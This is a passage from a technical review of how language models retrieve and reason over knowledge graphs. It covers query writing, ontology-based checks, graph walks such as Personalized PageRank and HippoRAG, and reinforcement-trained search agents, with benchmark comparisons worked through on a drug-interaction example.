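LinkQ was more accurate than GPT-4 alone on every type of question. It did best on comparisons, such as which of two basketball players has won more awards, with 91.7%. On multi-hop questions it scored 75%, against 16.7% for GPT-4 alone. Its score fell to 54.2% on intersection questions, where the answer must meet two or more conditions, but GPT-4 alone scored 12.5%. GPT-4 alone did best on yes/no questions, with 54.2%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

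These scores are higher than someone who asks only once should expect from either system, because a question counted as correct if any of three attempts succeeded. The comparison mainly shows that a model writes much better queries when it can look up identifiers and relations. It provides little evidence about whether using a graph works better than relying on the model's memory, since both systems had to write queries.

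Two cybersecurity experts then tried LinkQ on BRON, a graph that connects attack techniques with software weaknesses and vulnerabilities. Both used BRON in their work and doubted that a language model could navigate it. They were surprised when LinkQ answered a question they had previously found difficult: which five techniques are most common across all the attacker groups in the graph?

LinkQ did not invent any results during the session, but it sometimes reported no data when data existed. This usually happened because the model had not explored enough of the graph to structure the query correctly. The experts could often fix the problem by telling LinkQ which relation to use, but a newcomer to the graph probably couldn't. The experts asked for a ranked list of possible queries when the model is uncertain, and for a way to find entities by their written descriptions. *LinkQ* (2024), the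 paper that introduced the system, also describes an interface that draws the query as a graph so that users can look for mistakes.

### When the query returns nothing

A query may return nothing because the answer is no, because the graph is missing data, or because the query is faulty. If a model reports an empty result as "no statin interacts with clarithromycin", it makes an unsupported and dangerous medical claim.

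If a query returns nothing, it is reasonable to let the model check its identifiers and relations and try again. If the result is still empty, the system should abstain, report that the query found nothing, and show the query so that someone like the BRON experts has a chance to correct it.

When retrieval fails, many models answer from memory instead. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues found that when the graph covered less than half of the entities in a question, the model's answers were still right 77.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% at full coverage. The user therefore often gets a correct answer, but a developer who looks only at accuracy may not notice that retrieval has failed.

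### GPT-4 over tables and over a graph

Companies keep most of their structured data in SQL tables, so they could have a model write SQL and skip the graph. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. It comes from data.world, which sells knowledge-graph software and employed all three researchers. They tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database. The prompt for SQL contained the definitions of 13 tables, while the prompt for SPARQL, the graph's query language, contained an ontology of the same business. Neither prompt included examples.

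They ran the questions repeatedly in September and October 2023 and counted a query as correct if it returned the same data as an expert's query. GPT-4 averaged 16.7% over SQL and 54.2% over the graph. It failed every attempt at 27 of the 43 questions over SQL, compared with five over the graph. It scored zero over SQL on questions that needed more than four tables.

GPT-4 also made different kinds of mistakes in the two query languages. In SQL, it invented column names, filter values and joins between tables. In SPARQL, Sequeda and colleagues saw no invented relations, but GPT-4 reversed links or took the wrong path between two entities. For example, it might link an insurance claim directly to a policy when the ontology connects them through a coverage record.

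The graph in this test was virtual, meaning that data.world's software translated each SPARQL query into SQL and ran it on the original tables. Every answer that GPT-4 found through the graph was therefore also available through SQL. The graph added an ontology and a set of mappings, written by people who understood the data. Sequeda and colleagues conclude that context is crucial. They did not test whether GPT-4 would do as well over SQL with good descriptions of the tables, the comparison a company would need before paying for a graph. The tables also held only a couple of rows each, so a wrong query could sometimes return the right data by chance.

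### Checking the query against the ontology

A reversed link breaks the ontology's rules, so a program can catch it before the database runs the query. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, added such a check to the same benchmark. In their example, the model is asked for the policies that an agent sold and writes `?agent :soldByAgent ?policy`, but the ontology defines this relation as running from a policy to an agent. The program, which uses no language model, outputs an English sentence describing the conflict, and GPT-4 rewrites the query. If the query still fails after three rewrites, the system returns "unknown".

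With the check, GPT-4 answered 72.55% of questions correctly and 19.44% wrongly, and returned "unknown" for the other 8%. The table gives the results of both studies:

| Questions | SQL, 2023 (% correct) | Graph, 2023 (% correct) | Graph with check, 2024 (% correct) | Graph with check, 2024 (% unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.7 | 54.2 | 72.55 | 8 |
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5 | 71.1 | 76.67 | 12.87 |
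| Complex, up to four tables | 37.4 | 66.9 | 75.10 | 6.02 |
| Simple, more than four tables | 0 | 35.7 | 76.33 | 3.45 |
| Complex, more than four tables | 0 | about 39 | 60.62 | 8.40 |

The check and repair probably improved accuracy by less than the nearly 30 points that Allemang and Sequeda credit to them. That figure is based on 42.88% of answers being correct at the first attempt. But a first attempt counted as correct only if it also passed the check, so any correct query that the check rejected by mistake would count as a repair. Compared with the 2023 score, the gain is about 18 points. Some of the gain may come from how answers were presented, since 30% of the rule violations were for returning an internal identifier instead of something a person could read.

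The repair prompt contains the faulty query and the list of problems, but not the original question, so GPT-4 could produce a query that satisfies the ontology but answers a different question. data.world also had a commercial interest in the result, because its customers were already using a product that included the check and repair.

Orzechowski and colleagues, who have no stated tie to data.world, tested the same eight rules on newer models but did not repeat the comparison with SQL. In their main test, seven models each tried 210 template-generated UniProt questions three times. Of the resulting answers, 3,383 came with a query that could be checked. The rules flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers, but also 90.2% of the right ones. Many of these flags came from the two rules against returning identifiers, which make little sense here because the answers are supposed to contain identifiers.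 Without those two rules, the check flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of right ones.

They also built their own check from UniProt's published ontology. It flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of right ones, which is hardly better than flagging answers at random. One reason is that ontologies don't always match their data. UniProt's ontology defines one property as a decimal number, but all 139 of its values are integers. When the models got one chance to revise each flagged answer, they corrected 28 wrong answers and made five right ones wrong, a small net gain.

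An ontology can't reveal most of the remaining errors. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing would have caught only 2.5% of the wrong answers, because nearly all of them came from queries that returned plausible results.

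The best models now write far better queries than GPT-4 did in 2023, at least for some questions. Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of the generated UniProt questions correctly without an ontology. But it scored only 11.8% on 170 questions written by people. That score may understate the quality of the answers, because the researchers required an exact match with the expected result, but it is still a reason not to rely on generated questions.

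Readable names seem to matter a lot. When the researchers replaced the names in Rhea, a public database of biochemical reactions, with meaningless codes, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 92.1% to 30.0%. Part of the drop could be because the codes kept the models from using what they remembered about Rhea. But Sonnet answered every question correctly on a private graph of nearly a billion triples, and Qwen3.8 answered 98.1% correctly, so memory of the graph can't be essential. The importance of readable names also fits the insurance benchmark, where people had given GPT-4 a well-labelled view of the data.

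### What running a query guarantees

The same query on the same version of a graph returns the same results. If a fixed template then copies those results into a sentence, the wording can't vary or add facts. But the model may write a different query each time someone asks the question, so the answer can still change.

*OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) produces queries from fixed SPARQL templates instead of using a language model to write them. The templates cover five types of question about stock markets, such as which companies outperformed both their sector and the market. Each finding comes with the observations that are supposed to justify it, and an audit checks whether those observations are enough without any others from the graph.

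The audit found faults in the system's output. Two of the 21 original findings flagged a company for unusual trading volume but gave only its share-price return as evidence. For Indonesian companies, a figure labelled "cumulative abnormal return" was a plain sum of ordinary returns, although it should measure performance relative to the market. The database would return the same mislabelled figure every time someone ran the query.

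Nasir and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the data. Rules about the graph's structure caught all eight malformed entries, such as text in place of a number, but none of the 12 corruptions that changed the meaning and kept the format intact. Additional checks on the findings, evidence and sources caught ten of these 12. They missed a small change to a number that left the conclusion the same, and a false source whose identifier had been changed to match.

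OntoKG-EQ handles missing data well. Applied to hospital waiting times in England, it found that 91 of the 532 healthcare providers with data met a 92% threshold. Another listed provider had no figures, and the system reported its result as unavailable instead of treating it as zero. None of this requires a graph database, though. An ordinary SQL database gave the same results for the two stock-market questions that Nasir and colleagues compared.

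The wording of an answer may also not show what the graph contributed. According to Nasir and colleagues, Ahmad and Khan removed graph retrieval from a question-answering system in *Evaluating GraphRAG for Traceable and Interpretable Question Answering* (2026). The answers still matched the reference texts about as well, but they no longer had traceable evidence behind them. Ahmad and Khan also found that BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores based on shared words and phrases, were only weakly related to how well the graph supported an answer. A model that answers "simvastatin, through CYP3A4" from memory would get a perfect score on these measures without running a query.

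## Finding connected evidence by walking and ranking the graph

A query works only if it uses the right relations in the right direction. Searching outward from the entities in the question works better when the wording is vague, but unlike a query, it can't guarantee that every result meets the question's conditions.

The main difficulty is that the number of paths multiplies with each hop. If every node has 50 links, about 2,500 two-hop paths and 125,000 three-hop paths lead away from the starting node. To narrow these down, a system can let a language model choose which links to follow at each hop, spread a score outward from the starting node, train a model to recognise useful facts, or summarise whole regions of the graph in advance.

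### Beam search guided by a language model

Beam search explores a graph one hop at a time and keeps only the few most promising paths after each hop. The number of paths it keeps is the width, and the maximum number of hops is the depth. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have a general-purpose language model choose the paths, with no extra training. For the question about which statin interacts with clarithromycin, their system, ToG, would work roughly like this:

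1. The model picks clarithromycin as the starting entity.
2. A program lists every relation attached to clarithromycin, in both directions. In a full-sized graph these might include "inhibits", "treats" and "can cause". The model selects the relations most likely to help and scores them from 0 to 1.
3. The program follows those relations and lists the entities at the other end. The model scores these too, and the search keeps the best paths, such as clarithromycin —inhibits→ CYP3A4.
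4. The model judges whether the paths are enough to answer the question. If not, the search continues from CYP3A4, where it can find simvastatin and then confirm that simvastatin is a statin.

The output is a small set of paths, which the model uses to write its answer.

With width N and depth D, each hop takes up to N calls to score relations, up to N calls to score entities, and one call to judge the evidence. Writing the answer takes one more, so the maximum is 2ND + D + 1. ToG sets both to three, which gives a maximum of 22 calls, not counting the one that picks the starting entity. Many searches stop early, and the average was 14.3 calls on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP.

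Sun and colleagues also tested cheaper versions, on 1,000 questions from each set, with GPT-3.5 as the language model:

| Version | Maximum calls | CWQ accuracy (%) | WebQSP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToG | 22 | 58.8 | 76.2 |
| ToG-R, which picks entities at random | 13 | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| SentenceBERT scores relations and entities by vector similarity | 4 | 51.7 | 66.3 |
| BM25 scores relations and entities by shared words | 4 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
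| No graph, written-out reasoning | 1 | 37.6 | 62.0 |

On WebQSP, the search that relied on shared words did worse than GPT-3.5 with no graph. One likely reason is that a useful relation often shares no words with the question. For example, the drug question is about what "interacts with" clarithromycin, but the link to follow is "inhibits".

ToG-R does about as well as the full system, which suggests that choosing relations matters more than choosing entities. The comparison isn't clean, because ToG-R also shows the model all the candidate entities before sampling from them. For the drug question, the model would need to answer while the full list of drugs that CYP3A4 metabolises was still in the prompt. If the search continued with three drugs picked at random, they probably wouldn't include a statin.

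Beam search typically fails by dropping the right path early. As with missing links, the risks multiply. A three-hop search makes six choices, and if each independently keeps the right item 90% of the time, the right path survives only 53% of the time. Keeping several paths makes each choice less likely to lose the right one. When Sun and colleagues kept only the best path at each depth, accuracy fell to 30.1% on CWQ and 46.1% on WebQSP, well below the scores with no graph. Keeping more paths and searching deeper both helped, but the gains shrank beyond a depth of three, mainly because few of the questions need more hops.

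If ToG reaches the maximum depth without enough evidence, the model answers from its own memory. Roughly 20% of ToG's correct answers came from the model's memory alone, and about 7% combined memory with the paths. In about 21% of correct answers, the paths shared no relation with the reference query. Sun and colleagues see these paths as new routes to the answer, but the model could have answered from memory in many of these cases.

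Errors in the graph can also lead the search to wrong answers. When asked for the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, a baseball team, ToG followed an outdated triple to "Bright House Field". GPT-3.5 without a graph gave a later name, "Spectrum Field", which Sun and colleagues counted as correct, although the stadium had become BayCare Ballpark in 2021. ToG's path does show which triple to fix.

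Later systems keep the beam search but change other parts of the method. Think-on-Graph 2.0 also retrieves text about the entities it reaches, according to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025). *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) lets users choose how much of the narrowing the language model does, from none to all. In its tests, summarising paths before the model reads them cut the input by up to 36% on WebQSP. Some newer systems use reinforcement learning to train the model to search.

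### Personalized PageRank

Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm originally behind Google search, ranks every node by how closely it is connected to the starting nodes, without calling a language model for each link. For example, a walker might start at clarithromycin and, at each step, either jump back to the start or follow a random link from the current node. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes a node's score as the long-run probability of finding the walker there.

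The standard way to compute the scores is to repeat this update for every node v until the numbers settle:

```
p′(v) = α · s(v) + (1 − α) · Σ p(u) / d(u)
```

- p(v) is the node's current score, and p′(v) is its next score.
- α is the probability of jumping back to the start.
- s(v) is the node's share of the starting weight. Here it is 1 for clarithromycin and 0 for every other node.
- Σ adds up the terms for all the neighbours u of v.
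- d(u) is the number of links that u has, so each neighbour divides its score equally among its links.

Take the original five-triple drug graph, let the walker follow links in both directions, and set α to 0.5:

| Step | clarithromycin | CYP3A4 | simvastatin | statin | myopathy | pravastatin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
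| 3 | 0.563 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.292 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Final | 0.576 | 0.302 | 0.087 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

At step 1, half of the score returns to clarithromycin and half moves to CYP3A4. At step 2, CYP3A4 has a score of 0.5 and two links, so simvastatin receives 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. Pravastatin gets nothing until step 4, because the walker can reach it only through simvastatin and "statin". Simvastatin's final score is 21 times pravastatin's.

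The question also mentions statins, so a system might start from both "clarithromycin" and "statin", with half of the weight on each. Simvastatin then ends with 0.130 and pravastatin with 0.078. Simvastatin still ranks higher because it is close to both starting nodes, but its lead is much smaller.

The update has no term for the type of relation. Suppose a program reads the sentence about pravastatin and adds a link labelled "not significantly metabolised by". The walker follows this link just as it follows any other. When it starts from clarithromycin alone, simvastatin now scores 0.061 and pravastatin 0.056, although the new link means that the enzyme hardly affects pravastatin.

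### HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2

*HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to find passages of text. Before anyone asks a question, a language model extracts triples from each passage. The program also links names with similar vectors instead of merging them into one node, and counts how often each name appears in each passage.

A language model picks out the named entities in a question, and the program matches each to the closest node in the graph. The program then runs Personalized PageRank from those nodes with α set to 0.5. A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the names it contains, counting repeats. The highest-ranked passages go to the model that writes the answer.

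This gives the three sentences about clarithromycin, simvastatin and pravastatin scores of 0.85, 0.39 and 0.38 when the graph includes the "not significantly metabolised by" link and has one node for both names of CYP3A4. The pravastatin sentence scores nearly as high as the simvastatin sentence, mainly because both mention CYP3A4. As with LinearRAG, though, the model reads the sentences themselves, including the "not".

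Starting from several entities at once helps when many paths lead away from each. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested a search for a drug that treats chronic lymphocytic leukaemia by interacting with the protein p53. HippoRAG ranked the passage on the correct drug, chlorambucil, first. Neither plain retrieval nor IRCoT, which alternates retrieval with reasoning, ranked it in the top three. This is one of a handful of hand-built examples, so it only illustrates the idea. HippoRAG was also 10 to 30 times cheaper than IRCoT when answering questions.

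To find out what each part contributes, Gutiérrez and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HippoRAG and measured the share of needed passages in the top five. They used 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop sets, with GPT-3.5 extracting the triples unless stated otherwise:

| Version | MuSiQue (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
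| No walk, starting nodes only | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 56.2 |
| No walk, starting nodes and their neighbours | 38.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 59.2 |
| No links between similar names | 50.2 | 85.6 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| REBEL, a specialised extraction model, instead of GPT-3.5 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 59.2 | 58.4 |

The walk clearly matters, and giving direct neighbours some score is a poor substitute. But switching to REBEL, which extracted about half as many triples, lowered performance almost as much as removing the walk.

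Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue. They traced 48 to how it processes the question, 28 to wrong or missing triples, and 24 to the walk. For a question about when an internet browser's version of Windows 8 became available, HippoRAG started only from "Windows 8" and not from the browser.

HippoRAG 2, which Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From RAG to Memory*, compares the whole question with every triple and keeps the five closest. A language model then removes any that are irrelevant. The walk starts from up to five names in the remaining triples. Passages are now nodes too, linked to the names they contain, and each gets a small starting weight based on its similarity to the question.

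With Llama-3.3-70B as the language model, the full system found 87.1% of the needed passages on average across the same three sets. It found 86.4% without the model's filter and 81.0% without passage nodes. It found 74.6% when it matched only the named entities in the question, also without a filter. Most of the benefit comes from choosing better starting points, and the filter adds little. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the questions centre on named entities, matching names did slightly better than the full system.

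The walk sometimes fails even when the starting points are good. Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 HippoRAG 2 failures, and in half of them, at least half of the starting names appeared in the needed passages.

### Learning which triples and paths are useful

If developers have many questions with known answers, they can train a model to select evidence. They rarely know which triples an answer depends on, so several systems use the shortest paths from the entities in the question to the answer as training examples.

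RoG uses a language model to propose a relation path, then looks it up in the graph. It trains the model on the sequences of relations along such paths and also trains it to use the retrieved paths. At question time, RoG prompts the model for "a valid relation path" that could help (*Reasoning on Graphs*, 2023). For the drug question, a good relation path would be "inhibits", then "metabolised by" in reverse, then "is a". If the proposed path contains the wrong relation, the lookup may find nothing or return a path that exists in the graph but is irrelevant.

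GNN-RAG, a system by Mavromatis and Karypis, works backwards from likely answers. It trains a graph neural network to tell which nodes in the graph answer a question. Such a network gives each node a vector and updates it repeatedly from the vectors of its neighbours. Jelodar and colleagues write the general update like this:

```
h′(v) = φ( h(v), ⊕ ψ( h(v), h(u), e(u,v) ) )
```

Here h(v) is node v's current vector, h′(v) is its next one, and e(u,v) is a vector for the link between v and its neighbour u. The function ψ turns each neighbour into a message, ⊕ combines the messages, for example by averaging them, and φ uses the result to update the node. Unlike Personalized PageRank, the network can use the type of each relation. After two updates, simvastatin's vector can reflect clarithromycin, which is two hops away. GNN-RAG then gives a language model the shortest paths between the question's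 entities and the most likely answers. If the network misses the right answer, those paths lead to wrong answers.

Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, argue that searching only for paths can miss evidence, because some questions need a subgraph with branches. Their system, SubgraphRAG, uses a small neural network to score each triple separately. The network takes vectors for the question, subject, relation and object, along with an encoding of the triple's position relative to the question's entities, and learns to predict whether the triple lies on one of the shortest paths. The K highest-scoring triples go to the language model, and developers can choose a larger K for a model that handles long prompts well.

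SubgraphRAG encodes position by giving the question's entities a value of 1 and all other nodes 0. In each round, every node takes the average value of the nodes that point to it. A separate calculation follows the links in reverse. If clarithromycin is the only starting entity, CYP3A4 gets 0.5 after one round, the average of clarithromycin's 1 and simvastatin's 0. The triple "simvastatin metabolised by CYP3A4" therefore has one end near the starting entity, while "pravastatin is a statin" has neither end near it. In tests by Li and colleagues, this encoding worked better than using a graph neural network or only marking the starting entities. They point out that standard graph neural networks can't compute the distance from each node to the question's entities.

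Scoring triples separately is fast because it can run in parallel. But the K highest-scoring triples may not connect, so SubgraphRAG might select the first and last links of a chain and leave out the middle one.

The training paths can also be misleading. Suppose the graph lists both clarithromycin and simvastatin as drugs. The path between them through "drug" is as short as the path through CYP3A4, and both count as good evidence in the training data. If many questions have such shortcuts, the network could learn to select facts that don't help explain the answer.

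*Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, December 2025) describes PathHD, a variant that takes less compute and needs no trained scorer. PathHD gives each relation a long random vector made of small matrices, and represents a path by multiplying its relations' matrices in sequence. Order matters in matrix multiplication, so "founded by" followed by "CEO of" gets a different vector from the reverse. PathHD encodes a plan of the relations that the question needs in the same way, compares it with each candidate path, and gives the three closest paths to a language model in a single call.

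Liu and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of systems that make many language model calls, with 40 to 60% less delay. They say ToG makes three to eight calls per question, fewer than Sun and colleagues measured. In their ablations, replacing the order-sensitive multiplication with a simple order-insensitive one lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.9% on WebQSP and from 71.5% to 68.8% on CWQ. Taking the top path's answer without the final language model call lowered accuracy by less than a point on either dataset.

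Random vectors for "metabolised by" and "broken down by" would be almost unrelated, even though the phrases mean the same thing. PathHD therefore depends on a plan that uses the graph's own relation names. Liu and colleagues tested PathHD only on questions about Freebase and left medical and company graphs for future work.

### Summaries of clusters

Some questions, such as "What are the main kinds of drug interaction in these documents?", concern the whole collection, so no single path or short list of passages answers them. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG, which summarises the graph in advance to answer such questions.

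After a language model builds the graph, an algorithm divides it into clusters of nodes that have more links with each other than with the rest of the graph, and divides large clusters into smaller ones. The language model writes a summary of each cluster. When someone asks a broad question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of summaries, rates how helpful each one is, and combines the most helpful ones into a final answer.

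A model might summarize a cluster around CYP3A4 as "Several antibiotics raise the levels of statins by blocking liver enzymes." This is useful as an overview, but it omits which statins and which enzyme are involved, and it could suggest that pravastatin is one of those affected. Cluster summaries typically fail by losing details like these. The model may also introduce mistakes when it writes the summaries.

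In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, Gutiérrez and colleagues found that GraphRAG did poorly on simple factual questions. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions, its F1 was 46.9, below both plain text retrieval (61.9) and the model with no retrieval (54.9). They blame noise in the text that the language model generates. HippoRAG 2 avoids that noise by using its graph only to rank the original passages.

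GraphRAG also scored slightly lower than plain retrieval on questions about long stories, with an F1 of 23.0 compared with 25.7. This is weak evidence about broad questions, because F1 measures overlap with a reference answer and can penalise a good overview that uses different words.

Summaries are also harder to keep current. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that a system must summarise again when new data arrives, while HippoRAG can just add links.

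### Completeness, irrelevant material and crowded nodes

Keeping too little of what a search finds may lose a link that the answer depends on, but if too much is kept, the prompt costs more and the model may miss the evidence among irrelevant facts. Li and colleagues note that models can overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

PathHD was slightly more accurate when it sent the language model only the best three retrieved paths (86.2% on WebQSP and 71.5% on CWQ) than when it sent all of them (85.8% and 70.7%). The differences are small enough to be chance, but the shorter prompt was also about half a second faster.

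HippoRAG 2's filter carries the opposite risk, that of removing useful triples. Among the failures that Gutiérrez and colleagues examined, the share with no name from the needed passages in the selected triples rose from 7% before filtering to 26% after. The filter still improved retrieval slightly overall because it also removed misleading triples. If it removes every triple, HippoRAG 2 falls back on plain text retrieval.

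Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, make the choice harder. In beam search, the model has to compare a hub's many neighbours, while in Personalized PageRank the hub divides its score among them, so each receives little. If CYP3A4 had 100 links instead of two, simvastatin would receive 0.0025 at step 2 instead of 0.125, the same as each of the other 98 drugs linked to the enzyme. A walk from clarithromycin alone would do little to distinguish simvastatin from those drugs. Starting from "statin" as well would help, because the score from that node reaches only the statins.

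General categories cause a different problem. If clarithromycin also had a link to "drug", only half as much score would reach CYP3A4 at step 1. The rest would go to "drug" and raise the rank of every passage that contains the word.

HippoRAG partly corrects for common names by dividing each starting node's weight by the number of passages its name comes from. If "clarithromycin" comes from 10 passages and "statin" from 100, clarithromycin gets ten times the starting weight. Removing this adjustment lowered the share of needed passages found from 77.7% to 73.7% on HotpotQA and from 51.9% to 50.2% on MuSiQue, but made almost no difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The adjustment applies only to the starting nodes, so it doesn't correct for hubs in the middle of a path.

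Deleting hubs would be simpler, but it can remove useful paths. CYP3A4 is a hub, and without it no path through an enzyme connects clarithromycin to simvastatin. Deleting a node like "drug" may do little harm.

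## Models that search the graph over several rounds

Beam search follows a fixed routine, while newer systems let the model control more of the search. The model writes out its reasoning, queries the graph for facts, and uses the results to choose whether to query again, go back or answer. It does this in one continuous output, so it can still refer to earlier steps when choosing the next one.

### The loop on the example question

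*KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, April 2026) describes a system that lets a language model search the graph over several rounds as it writes. When the model writes an entity's name between two search markers, a program pauses the output and looks up the entity's links in both directions. The program ranks the neighbouring entities with a small graph neural network and inserts the most relevant triples into the text. The model then continues writing.

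To see a wrong turn, add two facts to the drug graph: clarithromycin inhibits OATP1B1, and OATP1B1 carries pravastatin. A search for the statin that interacts with clarithromycin, and for the enzyme involved, could then go like this:

1. The model searches for clarithromycin. The program returns "clarithromycin inhibits OATP1B1" and "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4".
2. The model picks OATP1B1 and searches for it. The program returns "OATP1B1 carries pravastatin".
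3. The model writes that pravastatin is a statin, but that OATP1B1 is a transport protein and the question asks for an enzyme. It calls the search program again with a setting named Backtrack switched on.
4. The program goes back to clarithromycin and offers the other candidate, CYP3A4.
5. The model searches for CYP3A4. The program returns "simvastatin metabolised by CYP3A4".
6. The model searches for simvastatin, confirms that it is a statin, and answers "simvastatin, through CYP3A4".

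On a longer path, if the previous entity has no other promising neighbour, the program goes back another level, and so on until it reaches the starting entity. To teach the model to notice errors, Wang and Yu inserted mistakes into correct chains of reasoning, added a correction after each mistake, and fine-tuned the model on these chains.

Backtracking only helps with mistakes that the model detects. Pravastatin does interact with clarithromycin, so if the question hadn't mentioned an enzyme, the model would probably have stopped at step 2. A beam search would follow OATP1B1 and CYP3A4 at once, so the model wouldn't need to detect an error, but it would take more calls.

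### Training by reinforcement

Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches a model to imitate the searches it has seen. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. KG-Reasoner fine-tunes a model on 500 worked examples to teach it the format, then uses reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions with 16 attempts at each.

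The reward for an attempt has three parts, which the program adds up:

- **Search:** 0.5 for each search, up to a maximum of 0.8.
- **Format:** 0.5 if the reasoning, searches and answer all have the right markers, otherwise 0.
- **Answer:** 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is

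```
A(i) = ( r(i) − mean(r) ) / std(r)
```

where r(i) is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the whole group. Here are four possible attempts at the drug question:

| Attempt | Search | Format | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches, "simvastatin, through CYP3A4" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | +1.41 |
| No search, same answer from memory | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.16 |
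| Two searches, "pravastatin, through CYP3A4" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | −0.16 |
| One search, wrong answer, missing marker | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.64. Training makes the model's first attempt more likely and its last attempt less likely. It also limits the size of each change so that the model doesn't drift too far from its starting point.

The search bonus encourages the model to search the graph even when it could answer from memory. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer follows from the triples. A model that searches twice and then answers correctly from memory, without using the results, also receives 2.3.

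If every attempt at a question earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. This often happens with easy questions, so Wang and Yu remove them after the first round of training. Impossible questions cause the same problem. *RANGER* (2026) makes its own training questions by hiding a link in the graph and asking the model to recover that fact. If the graph has no other evidence for the fact, the model can't find it by searching. Only a fairly small share of the questions seem to have been useful for training.

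Another weakness is that the whole attempt gets a single score. In the search above, the detour to OATP1B1 would get as much credit as the step to CYP3A4, because the final answer was right. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most search agents (models that run a loop like this one) still learn from a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding individual steps for finding entities that are closer to the answer in a graph.

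### Three trained systems compared

A month before KG-Reasoner, Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Hopper*, applied much the same method to smaller models. They added a fourth reward for sound reasoning, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B on the CWQ questions show what each stage contributed:

| Qwen2.5-7B on CWQ | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No graph | 31.25 |
| Graph search, no training | 44.82 |
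| Graph search, fine-tuned on worked examples | 51.84 |
| Graph search, reinforcement learning | 61.07 |

Wang and Yu also removed the rewards one at a time. Removing the answer reward lowered the score by 9.11 points, and removing the reasoning reward lowered it by 3.13. Removing either the search or the format reward lowered it by less than a point. The search reward mattered more in KG-Reasoner, where removing it lowered the CWQ score from 78.14% to 75.41%.

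KG-Hopper scored only 53.49% when it had no reference answers and GPT-4o judged correctness from its own knowledge. This is a problem for technical fields with few ready-made question sets, because the judging model's knowledge of the field may also be poor.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) also reward the path in *Explore-on-Graph*. They collect paths between the question's entities and the answer, and have Gemini 2.5 Flash discard those that don't fit the meaning of the question. This should remove shortcuts such as the path from clarithromycin to simvastatin through "drug". Each attempt then earns credit for the share of the remaining triples that appears in its reasoning.

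Adding the path reward raised the share of correct answers from 81.5% to 82.6% on CWQ and from 90.2% to 92.8% on WebQSP. It also shortened the output on CWQ by about a quarter. However, a triple counts if the names of its subject, relation and object appear anywhere in the reasoning, so a model could earn credit by copying triples without using them.

Despite its name, Explore-on-Graph doesn't search a graph database. The prompt already contains a subgraph for the question, and the model reasons over it without requesting anything more. This makes the task much easier than in the other two systems, which have to find their facts in Freebase:

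| System | Base model | Source of facts | CWQ (%) | WebQSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Searches Freebase | 78.14 | 93.15 |
| KG-Reasoner | Llama-3.1-8B | Searches Freebase | 69.27 | 87.68 |
| KG-Hopper | Qwen2.5-7B | Searches Freebase | 61.07 | 83.20 |
| KG-Hopper | Llama-3.1-8B | Searches Freebase | 58.20 | 76.90 |
| Explore-on-Graph | Qwen2.5-7B | Subgraph in the prompt | 82.7 | 90.7 |
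| Explore-on-Graph | Llama-3.1-8B | Subgraph in the prompt | 86.6 | 92.8 |

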